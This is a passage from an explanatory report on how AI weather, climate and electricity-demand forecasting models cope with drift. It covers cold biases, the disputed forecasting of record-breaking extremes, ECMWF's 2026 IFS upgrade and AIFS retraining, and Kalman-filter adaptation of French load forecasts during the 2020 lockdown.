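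Beucler and colleagues describe two tests that separate the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide. In one, a version of ACE2 received the observed, rising sea temperatures while carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. It warmed too little compared with the physics-based model it was built to imitate, apparently because it had learned to link carbon dioxide to warming that comes from the sea. In the other, the team connected a second version to a simple ocean model and suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. The simulated atmosphere violated conservation of energy by reaching its final, much warmer climate within about 90 days, far ahead of the slowly warming ocean.

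Because of the clock problem, Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide from their comparison of eight AI models. The rules required models to be trained on data from 1979–2014 and tested on 2015–2024, with observed sea temperatures supplied throughout. Most models were too cold in the test decade, but some followed the recent warming much better than others. The better ones included NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts, and two versions of the entirely learned ArchesWeather. A cold bias is therefore common in models with old training data, but its size depends on the model's design.

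Henn and colleagues also ran simulations with the entire sea surface warmed by 2°C and by 4°C, and the models' predictions diverged. No observations exist to show which was right, so evaluators can only judge whether a result is plausible by comparing it with physics-based simulations.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A model with a small average error can still fail in an unprecedented heatwave. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid point outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they used the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. Conditions in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many grid points.

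Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost all lead times, especially in the first five days. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft limit. The results for 2018 were similar. The researchers concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

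Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison mixed two kinds of forecast. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather. The AI models were trained to minimise an average error, usually the squared error, and the forecast that does this best is an average over all possible courses.

Suppose that, given everything known today, Saturday's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is the mean, 40°C. If the local record is 41°C, a model that gives this forecast predicts no record, although the chance of one is 40%.

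Suppose an evaluator looks only at the Saturdays when the record was broken. The remaining outcomes, 42 and 44°C, average 43°C, so a perfect forecast of the mean looks 3°C too low. If the evaluator keeps only temperatures above 43°C, the same forecast looks 4°C too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that the apparent underestimate of a perfect forecast of the mean never shrinks as the threshold rises. Errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken are therefore not enough to show that a model has a ceiling.

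Selecting cases by their outcome can distort a comparison, so Zhang and colleagues also examined cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and weighed missed records against false alarms. HRES still performed better. But most of these comparisons scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which HRES starts its forecasts.

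Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of two-day forecasts for records identified in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against ECMWF analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against ECMWF analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
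| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat records, the model with the smaller error depends on the reference. When each model is scored against its own reference, HRES has an error of 0.87 and GraphCast 1.42. Against ERA5, however, HRES's error is 2.27, which is larger than GraphCast's. The ranking also reverses for cold records. For wind, HRES has the smallest error under both references, so that part of the original finding is better supported, although the averaging of sharp wind peaks could still explain it.

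### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of a single average forecast by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same day. If 20 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast chance of a record is 40%. They tested ECMWF's physics-based ensemble against two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2.

WeatherNext 2 has a training objective that rewards a realistic range. As Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, explain, the training program draws two forecasts x₁ and x₂, compares them with the actual value y and minimises

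½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The first part penalises forecasts that are far from the truth. The second part rewards differences between the two forecasts, which keeps them from both converging on the middle value.

The comparison covered forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead, and again defined a heat record as a value above the 1979–2017 maximum. It used the Brier score to evaluate record probabilities. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the temperature breaks the record and 0 if it doesn't.

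| Ensemble | Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records above every member, all lead times |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | reference | 39–45% |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 14% better | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% better | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% |

The statistical correction adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread with a simple formula fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It nearly eliminated the gap in missed records, so the physics-based ensemble probably missed them mainly because its range was biased or too narrow, which is easy to correct. However, the corrected ensemble predicted about 39% more records than occurred, compared with about 3% more for WeatherNext 2.

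These scores used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. It contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI ensembles no longer led consistently, and ECMWF's ensemble gave better record probabilities three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 7–10% better than ECMWF's three days ahead and 16–19% better three and a half days ahead. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records, while ECMWF's missed 62–63%. The station measurements confirm the AI lead on heat, but the advantage three days ahead was smaller than against the operational analysis, and every ensemble missed far more records.

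### Which records were new to the models?

A value above the 1979–2017 record is outside a model's training data only if those data end in 2017, as they did for Pangu-Weather and FuXi. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019. Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast fine-tuned on data from 2016–2021, which include the test year, and HRES still beat it on records. A lack of recent data therefore can't fully explain that result.

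The same question applies to the reply. For their 2022 forecasts, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 were trained on data up to the end of 2021, so some of the "records" in the test may have been lower than values already in that data. Google DeepMind also used 2022 to compare designs while developing WeatherNext 2, which may have slightly favoured that model.

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed this gap by counting only values beyond the extremes of 1979–2021, a period that ends later than any training data in their test. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, using a score that measures errors only above the old record (or below it, for cold). The score covers all days, so false alarms count too. For forecasts two days ahead, checked against ERA5, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Three of them scored 16–19% better for wind, while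 GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse.

The advantage in forecasting heat grew to 55–62% for values at least two standard deviations beyond the old record. But only 28 cases that year were so extreme, and many of the gains came from days without a record. For WeatherNext 2, fewer or smaller false alarms accounted for about 99% of the improvement at the record threshold. When a heat record was broken, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 3% worse than ECMWF's, although scoring only those cases favours systems that predict extremes too often. Fewer false alarms help a city that issues heat warnings, but there is weaker evidence that AI ensembles better predict how severe an unprecedented heatwave will be.

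A local record is also a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems, because a global model learns from other regions too. The United Kingdom first reached 40°C in July 2022, but hotter countries had done so before. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

On present evidence, Zhang and colleagues are right to caution against basing an extreme-weather warning on a single uncorrected AI forecast. They also claim that ensembles trained on the same history probably face similar limits, but this has little support so far for heat. In June 2026 they were testing such ensembles and still suspected a problem, as Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*. Even single AI forecasts contain more information about extremes than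 their uncorrected output shows. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to each model's forecasts and found the AI forecasts more informative about extremes in most settings. Both ensemble studies cover only 2022, so a longer test could change these conclusions.

Averaging makes hot extremes too cool and cold extremes too warm, so it may also explain part of the hot-day error that Landsberg and Barnes found. Pangu-Weather was 0.34°C too cold at the hot end and 0.12°C too warm at the cold end. If averaging affects both ends equally, these errors would reflect a general cold shift of 0.11°C and an averaging effect of 0.23°C. For FourCastNet, each effect would be about 0.45°C. More recent training data would reduce only the cold shift.

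### What retraining can fix, and what it can't

To move a model's average year forward, developers need to give recent years more weight. Google does this for WeatherGen by forecasting each year with a version fine-tuned on data from 2016 up to the start of that year, according to Alet and colleagues. For the 2022 forecasts, the average year of the fine-tuning data is only about three and a half years behind. None of these studies measures how much such fine-tuning reduces the cold bias. A short run of recent years also contains few rare events, so a model that relies on it too heavily could become worse at forecasting extremes.

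Retraining takes a moderate amount of computing by a large company's standards. Training each of WeatherNext 2's four component models from scratch took about 490 chip-days on specialised chips, but only about three days in real time because many chips ran in parallel. Testing makes the training data less recent, because a year set aside for testing cannot also be used for training. Google DeepMind fixed the design, trained on data up to the end of 2022 and tested on 2023.

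However often developers retrain a weather model, they can add an unprecedented event, such as a record-breaking heatwave, to the training data only after it has caused damage. The problem is worse for climate models, because nobody can check a projection for 2060 against observations until then.

Simulations can supply some of the missing examples. A physics-based model can simulate climates with two or four times today's carbon dioxide, and an AI model can learn from the results. Beucler and colleagues report that a version of ACE2 trained on present-day, doubled and quadrupled levels reproduced a simulation with tripled carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data. A later version, ACE2S-SHiELD+, was also trained on simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random while the sea warmed. Because carbon dioxide no longer tracked sea temperature, the model separated their effects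 better, while needing about 25% fewer training samples than either of its predecessors. But a successful test shows only that the AI model matches the physics-based one, and physics-based climate models give different estimates of how much the Earth will warm.

Landsberg and Barnes mention another possible remedy, which is to choose inputs whose range stays similar as the climate changes. For example, warm air can hold more water vapour, so the amount of vapour in a hotter world may exceed anything in the training data. Relative humidity, which compares that amount with the maximum the air can hold, stays within a similar range. This method addresses input drift but not concept drift.

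Developers can also build known physics into the model. The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA) calculates airflow and radiation with physical equations and uses learned components for processes such as turbulence in clouds. Its model therefore doesn't have to infer the direct effect of carbon dioxide on radiation from a historical record in which many variables rose together. CliMA learns the behaviour of snow from data because today's range of latitudes and altitudes plausibly covers the conditions of a warmer world.

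A lighter form of constraint corrects a forecast while the model generates it. *WIND* (Aich, Fürst and colleagues, 2026) kept the total mass of dry air constant this way, and its forecasts were about as accurate as without the constraint. Such a rule prevents one kind of impossible result but doesn't determine how much the climate should warm.

Probabilistic training addresses a different fault, the tendency of models to average away record-breaking weather. It lets a model give such events a realistic probability, but it adds no information about future climates, and an ensemble's forecasts can still be too cold overall.

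Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run physics-based and AI models side by side. Beucler and colleagues point out that AI weather models still depend on physics-based systems for most of their training data and, generally, for the starting conditions of each new forecast.

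## The 2026 upgrade of Europe's weather system and its effect on AI models

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF switched its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) to a new version, Cycle 50r1, which is more accurate overall. But in tests before the switch, several AI models that take their starting conditions from the IFS became less accurate when they started from the new version's estimate of current weather instead of the old version's.

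### Where AI models depend on the IFS

ECMWF produces that estimate, the analysis, by combining observations with a short IFS forecast. Where observations are sparse, the analysis depends more on the IFS's equations. If ECMWF changes those equations or how it combines the data, the same observations produce a different analysis.

AI models usually take the starting conditions for their forecasts from the IFS and train on ERA5, which ECMWF built with the version of the IFS it ran in 2016. Some developers also fine-tune their models on more recent analyses to fit the system that will supply the inputs.

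All of this applies to ECMWF's own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in operation since February 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), the team first trained version 1.1 to forecast six hours ahead, using ERA5 data for 1979–2022 and 260,000 training steps. They then trained it for about 7,900 more steps on operational analyses for 2016–2022 to forecast up to 72 hours ahead. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS had errors 5–15% lower than the IFS for most variables, so a loss of accuracy would affect some of the best forecasts available.

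An IFS upgrade causes input drift, because an AI model receives different numbers for the same weather. It can also cause some concept drift, because training programs and evaluators usually treat a later analysis as the right answer. If a new version estimates colder air above sea ice, both the input and the right answer change, and the relation between them may too.

### False rain in 2025

An earlier change to the IFS had already caused a fault in AIFS. The first operational version of AIFS added soil moisture to its inputs and outputs, and its forecasts were good at first. Pinnington (2026) reports in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* that after a new IFS cycle changed the soil moisture values in the analysis, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system.

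The false rain kept appearing at the same places, including one in the Fens in England and another in southern Mongolia, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. It was often 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. Rain makes soil wet, so the two occur together in the training data, and AIFS had partly learned to predict rain from wet soil. This did little harm until the soil moisture values changed.

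ECMWF made an emergency fix to soil moisture in the IFS on 14 May 2025 and later apologised to users for not telling them sooner (ECMWF, 2025). It also retrained AIFS, giving soil moisture 100 times less weight in the training objective. The resulting version 1.1, released that summer, was about as accurate overall and no longer produced the false rain. Correcting the input alone would have left the faulty relation in the model, and another change in soil moisture could have exposed it again.

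### ECMWF's test of early 2026

Cycle 50r1 changed the analysis more than a typical upgrade does. It introduced a new model of the ocean and sea ice, and it made the starting conditions of the ocean and the atmosphere more consistent with each other (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025, *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*). *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) lists further changes, such as using all temperature observations taken two metres above the ground, and reports that IFS forecasts of most surface conditions improved by 1–4%.

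*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) tested the upgrade's effect on five AI models before the switch: ECMWF's own AIFS v1.1 and four models from outside ECMWF, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora. The researchers ran each model for 21 January to 20 March 2026, once from the old version's analysis and again from a trial analysis made with Cycle 50r1.

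The researchers measured the root-mean-square error and bias (average error) of forecasts up to ten days ahead in the Northern Hemisphere. They evaluated forecasts of temperature and air pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere, and of temperature and wind near the ground.

The IFS's own errors fell. The accuracy of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed, while GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS v1.1 became less accurate, GraphCast most of all. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that two-metre temperature errors rose by up to 20% for the first version of AIFS.

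The average bias over the hemisphere stayed about the same, but it changed more in some regions. GraphCast's forecasts for six days ahead became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and its errors there grew. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that the new treatment of sea ice may be the cause.

The team scored forecasts of the upper atmosphere against the analysis the forecasts had started from, so the reference changed along with the input. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it affected all five models and only three did worse. The team scored forecasts of conditions near the ground against weather station measurements, which don't depend on the IFS version. Those results were similar, though more variable.

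### Why the fine-tuned models lost more

The three models that lost accuracy had all been fine-tuned on operational analyses. This step normally improves forecasts, because ERA5 and the operational analysis differ systematically. But it also makes the model more dependent on the exact properties of the analysis, which an upgrade can change.

The kiosk's original rule from the first section, for example, was ten tubs for every degree above 10°C, fitted to official temperatures. Suppose the owner instead uses a thermometer on a sunny wall, which always reads two degrees too high. On a 20°C day, the rule then predicts 120 tubs instead of 100. Refitting the rule to the wall thermometer, as ten tubs for every degree above 12°C, removes the error.

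Then the owner moves the thermometer to a cold corner, where it reads two degrees too low. On a 20°C day it shows 18°C, and the refitted rule, which had no error before the move, predicts 60 tubs, 40 too few. The original rule would predict 80 tubs, an error of 20, the same size as before the move.

Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet resemble the original rule in the example. They were trained only on ERA5, so the operational analysis already differed somewhat from their training data, and the upgrade replaced one mismatch with another of similar effect. The example exaggerates in one respect, because the ECMWF test measured how much each model changed, and a fine-tuned model can lose accuracy and still be better than one without fine-tuning.

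The comparison also covers only five models, which differ in design as well as in training, so it can't prove on its own that fine-tuning caused the difference. Fine-tuning the next version of AIFS on the new analysis recovered much of the loss, which makes that explanation more convincing.

### Training on the new version before the switch

Developers can produce examples of a software change in advance, which they cannot do for a pandemic or a new competitor. ECMWF could run an early version of Cycle 50r1 on past weather and train AIFS on the results before the upgrade took effect.

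But the prototype data covered only about five months, mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024, according to Clare and colleagues. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using it. One added a final round of fine-tuning on the prototype data alone. Depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the model either fitted those few months too closely or failed to learn the new analysis properly.

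The other method, a form of replay, mixed the prototype data with the older operational analyses during the normal fine-tuning stage. It worked better, and ECMWF used it for AIFS v2.

ECMWF released Cycle 50r1 and the new AIFS on the same day, starting with the forecasts for 06:00 UTC on 12 May, because the new cycle's inputs would have made the old AIFS worse. Its developers had compared the old and new versions on data from January to March, and users could examine representative test forecasts from 14 April. When the date of a drift is known, timing the update to match it is better than retraining on a regular schedule, because a model updated a month early would have been prepared for inputs it wasn't yet receiving.

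ECMWF stopped running the four external models in real time on the day of the upgrade instead of adapting them. Lost accuracy was only part of the reason, since the accuracy of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet had barely changed. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also mention that Pangu-Weather and Aurora don't forecast rain or snow, that the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had produced newer models, and that several national weather services now run their own AI models. Anyone can still run the retired models on ECMWF's open data, but they must now handle the changed inputs themselves.

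### How AIFS v2 performs

Whether AIFS v2 recovered the lost accuracy depends on the comparison. When Chantry and colleagues started both versions from the Cycle 50r1 analysis and scored them against it, v2 was clearly better than v1.1. This comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to upgrade AIFS, because the old analysis was about to be replaced.

They also compared v2 after the upgrade with v1.1 before it, scoring each against its own analysis. Many scores improved over the first five days of the forecast, but errors in two-metre temperature were as much as 30% higher in parts of the Arctic. Cycle 50r1 represents snow on sea ice differently, which changes the temperature just above the surface, and AIFS v2 had not fully learned the new pattern. The prototype data included only one winter month, December. Forecasts of near-surface temperature also got worse in the tropics, where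 the new ocean coupling had changed the analysis.

Clare and colleagues describe the remaining Arctic effect as small, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 30%. Part of the difference may come from what the forecasts were compared with. Chantry and colleagues found the losses less evident when they compared forecasts with observations. In that comparison, the ensemble version of AIFS v2 still generally forecast Arctic two-metre temperature better than the upgraded IFS did.

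AIFS v2 also contains improvements unrelated to the upgrade, which makes the effect of the prototype data harder to isolate. For example, it forecasts ocean waves with wave-height errors about 10% lower than those of the IFS. Its forecasts are also less smooth than before, which makes them more realistic but slightly worsens some error scores, because a sharp weather feature forecast in the wrong place counts as an error both there and where it actually occurs.

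In a presentation to users after the launch, ECMWF (2026) called AIFS's reaction to the more accurate analysis "unexpected" and said that the model's skill recovered only after retraining. ECMWF now thinks that every IFS upgrade that changes the starting conditions will very likely require an AIFS upgrade too. It provisionally planned AIFS version 3 for the last quarter of 2026. Chantry and colleagues expect more data from Cycle 50r1, covering more of the year, to improve that version further.

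### What it costs to adapt a model

ECMWF's published accounts of AIFS v2 don't give the cost of the adaptation, but a Canadian study provides a useful estimate of the computing needed. Subich (2025), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis*, adapted GraphCast to the Canadian weather service's analysis, which differs systematically from ERA5, most of all in stratospheric water vapour.

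Subich used data from July 2019 to December 2021, when one version of the Canadian system was in use. Training took about 224 hours on four NVIDIA A100 chips, or 37.4 chip-days. Google DeepMind's original training of GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's own chips, or roughly 900 chip-days, so the adaptation used about 4% as many. The cost comparison is only rough, because the two kinds of chip differ in speed, memory and price.

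The table gives the typical error, in °C, in forecasts of 2023 temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level. "Fine-tuned" refers to the model at the end of training.

| Starting data and model | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysis: physics-based forecast | 0.84 | 2.15 | 3.91 |
| Canadian analysis: original GraphCast | 1.35 | 2.38 | 3.74 |
| Canadian analysis: fine-tuned GraphCast | 0.70 | 1.75 | 3.50 |
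| ERA5: original GraphCast | 0.64 | 1.77 | 3.43 |
| ERA5: fine-tuned GraphCast (control run) | 0.62 | 1.83 | 3.72 |

With the Canadian analysis, the original GraphCast was less accurate than the physics-based forecast one and five days ahead. Fine-tuning cut its error by 48% at one day and 26% at five days, making it more accurate than the physics-based forecast.

Much of the short-range gain came from the first stages, which trained the model only on six-hour forecasts. These stages took 15% of the training time and lowered the one-day error from 1.35 to 0.75°C. The model's ten-day forecasts, however, were slightly worse after those stages than before them. Improving them required training on longer forecasts, which takes more computation.

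These figures could reflect two benefits of fine-tuning. It matched the model to the Canadian analysis, but it also added training data from 2019–2021, whereas the original training data ended in 2017. More recent data might help the model handle a warmer climate, or conditions such as sea ice that GraphCast doesn't receive as inputs.

To separate the two, Subich ran a control using the same procedure and dates but with ERA5 data. GraphCast was originally trained on ERA5, so any gain had to come from the recent period or the extra training, not a new input source. The gain at one day was only 0.02°C, compared with 0.65°C in the Canadian run. At five and ten days, the control model was worse than the original. It did better during the training period than afterwards, a sign that it had partly fitted the particular weather of those years.

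According to the study's abstract, the control run shows a benefit from recent data, but the results support this only for forecasts up to about three days ahead. Nearly all of the improvement in the Canadian run seems to come from matching the model to its new inputs. Operators may therefore gain much less from fine-tuning a model only to keep it up to date than from fine-tuning it after its input source changes.

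Canada upgraded its system again in December 2021, substantially changing the analysis. The 2023 test therefore used inputs from a newer version than the one that produced the fine-tuning data. The adapted model still beat the physics-based forecast, which shows that an upstream upgrade doesn't always make a fine-tuned model unusable. The study doesn't measure how much the upgrade reduced the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether another round of fine-tuning would have been worthwhile.

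The figure of 37.4 GPU-days also excludes much of the work. Google had not released GraphCast's training code, so Subich had to write a version that fitted into the memory of smaller chips. ECMWF has its own code, and Moldovan and colleagues report that the full training of AIFS v1.1 took only about three days on a supercomputer. For ECMWF in 2026, data from the new IFS version and time to test two systems together were scarcer than computing time.

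### Forecasting directly from observations

A more extensive solution is to stop using the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that is trained only on observations and makes its forecasts from the latest 30 hours of them. An IFS upgrade would no longer change its training data or inputs, and it can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* goes part of the way by adding recent satellite data to the model's inputs and station measurements to its training targets, partly because a model that relies on analyses alone inherits their biases.

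These designs depend directly on observations instead of on the analysis. Satellites fail, agencies replace instruments, and data arrive late or with errors. The process that produces the analysis currently handles many of these problems before an AI model receives its inputs. A model that works directly from observations has to handle them itself, and ECMWF lists planned and unplanned changes in the observing system among the challenges its prototype still faces.

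## Forecasting French electricity demand in a lockdown and an energy crisis

ECMWF chose the date of its change and could prepare its AI model for it, but French electricity forecasters could not prepare for the lockdown of March 2020. Demand fell within days, and nobody had data from an earlier French lockdown to train a model on. In autumn 2022 an energy crisis cut demand again, this time over several weeks and with no obvious starting date. Researchers, many of them at the supplier Électricité de France (EDF), have used both events to test ways of updating forecasts.

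Electricity is expensive to store, so supply has to match demand at every moment. EDF uses demand forecasts to plan its production, and the grid operator RTE uses them to keep the network balanced. Forecasters can usually use demand figures up to yesterday or this morning to predict tomorrow's demand, so the feedback delay is about as short as in weather forecasting.

### Demand as a sum of curves

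EDF's main forecasting tool is the generalised additive model (GAM), which treats demand as a sum of separate effects:

y<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>t,1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>t,2</sub>) + … + f<sub>d</sub>(x<sub>t,d</sub>) + ε<sub>t</sub>.

Here y<sub>t</sub> is demand at time t, β<sub>0</sub> is a constant, each x is an input such as the temperature, and ε<sub>t</sub> is the part of demand that the inputs don't explain. Each f is a curve that a program fits to past data, with a penalty on sharp bends. The temperature curve, for example, is high at low temperatures because electric heating is common in France.

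*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a generalized additive model (GAM) that predicts demand from the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. The model also uses smoothed temperatures, which average over recent hours or days, because a building that has been cold for two days needs more heating than one that has just begun to cool. The team fitted a separate model for each of the 48 half-hours of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

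The lockdown caused concept drift. A Tuesday in late March could have the same temperature as in earlier years, but demand was much lower because offices and shops were closed. The GAM partly followed the fall because the previous day's demand was one of its inputs. But it had also learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, including the jump each Monday when work resumes. Under lockdown, demand every day looked much like a Saturday's, so the changes it had learned were wrong. In the first few weeks, experts had to correct the model's forecasts.

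### Updating a few multipliers with a Kalman filter

A few days of lockdown data are not enough to fit all the curves again. Obst and colleagues therefore kept the curves fixed and attached a multiplier to each one:

ŷ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t,0</sub> + θ<sub>t,1</sub> f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>t,1</sub>) + … + θ<sub>t,d</sub> f<sub>d</sub>(x<sub>t,d</sub>),

where ŷ<sub>t</sub> is the forecast and the curves are rescaled to a common size. Only ten numbers now change over time, including the constant. The multipliers can strengthen or weaken the effect of temperature, but a month of spring lockdown cannot alter the shape of the curve that the model learned from years of winters and summers. This limits catastrophic forgetting.

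The team updated the multipliers with a Kalman filter, a method published in 1960 for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate of the quantity and a variance, P, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. In the simplest case it tracks a single number, the general level of demand, and each new observation leads to three calculations:

K = P / (P + σ²)

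new estimate = old estimate + K × (actual demand − forecast)

new P = (1 − K) × P + Q.

The noise variance σ² measures the random day-to-day variation in demand. Q is the uncertainty added at each step because the true level may have moved.

Suppose σ² is 1, so that a typical random error is 1 GW, and demand turns out 6 GW below the forecast. If P is 0.01, K is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01, and the estimate falls by only 0.06 GW. If P is 1, K is 0.5 and the estimate falls by 3 GW. Suppose also that demand stays 6 GW below the original forecast, Q is zero and there is no further noise. After a week, the forecast is still 5.6 GW too high if the filter started with P = 0.01, but 0.75 GW too high if it started with P = 1.

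The faster setting does worse in a calm period. If the true level never moves but Q is 0.5, P stays at 1, and the filter shifts its forecast each day by half of the latest error, which is partly or wholly noise. This raises the typical forecast error from 1 GW to about 1.15 GW, whereas with K at 0.01 the increase is only about 0.25%. A single unusual day causes a larger error. If a storm closes businesses and demand is 6 GW low, the fast filter's forecast for the next, normal day is 3 GW too low. The kiosk owner faced the same choice between a ten-day and a thirty-day average, but a Kalman filter can switch from slow to fast when P changes.

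### The spring of 2020

Obst and colleagues compared the fixed GAM with several adaptive versions. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a share of actual demand. The lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, but the team dated it from 16 March because behaviour had already changed.

| Model | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
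|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Static filter (Q = 0) | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Static filter with break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Dynamic filter (constant Q) | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Dynamic filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned GAM | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM adjusted from Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| "Every day is Saturday" GAM | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
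| Combination without Saturday GAM | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with Saturday GAM | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the fixed model's error rose from 1.39% to 4.83%. The best single adaptive model, the dynamic filter with a break, kept it to 2.73%, which was still about twice the normal level.

In the table, "break" means that the researchers chose to enter the date of the lockdown and made Q very large on that day. This makes P large and lets the filter adjust quickly, as in the example with P = 1. For the static filter, this change alone cut the error from 4.81% to 2.79%. The dynamic filter achieved a little over half of its improvement without the date and the rest with it. A forecaster could have entered the date at the time because a national lockdown is obvious, but many changes are not announced.

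In the first month, fine-tuning the whole GAM worked almost as well as the best filter. Fine-tuning started from the old coefficients and adjusted them to fit the new data in only 50 to 100 small steps. All these tests used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so they leave out the error that weather forecasts add in practice.

### Italian data and a deliberately wrong model

Because a filter cannot learn from a lockdown before it starts, Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, which had locked down on 9 March, a week before the French test period. They fine-tuned a similar model on the Italian data and recorded how its coefficients changed. They then scaled these changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model.

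On the first two days, this adjusted model had a typical error of 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the fixed GAM. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month, and from mid-April the adjusted model's error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the fixed GAM. When the team also fine-tuned it on French data as they arrived, the error fell to 1.72%. The Italian data were therefore useful as a starting point, provided that the model could soon be corrected with French data.

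Since different models were best at different times, the team also combined them in a weighted average whose weights changed after every observation. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, give a simple form of the rule. After each observation y, model j receives the credit

2 (ŷ − y)(ŷ − ŷ<sub>j</sub>),

where ŷ is the combined forecast and ŷ<sub>j</sub> is the model's own. Suppose the combined forecast is 60 GW and actual demand is 55 GW. A model that predicted 50 GW gains 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 points, because giving it more weight would have moved the average in the right direction. A model that predicted 62 GW loses 20 points. Models with a positive running total share the weight in proportion to it, and the others get none.

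A weighted average of this kind always lies between its lowest and highest component, so if every model predicts too much, the average will too, whatever the weights. This happened in March 2020, so Obst and colleagues added a GAM that treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error in the first month was 6.09%, worse than the fixed model's. But it predicted too little while the others predicted too much, and including it lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Without it, the combination did worse than the best single filter.

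The team added the Saturday model after seeing that lockdown days resembled Saturdays, so the 2.54% figure benefits from some hindsight. After mid-April, the extra model slightly raised the combination's error.

### Adapting without a date

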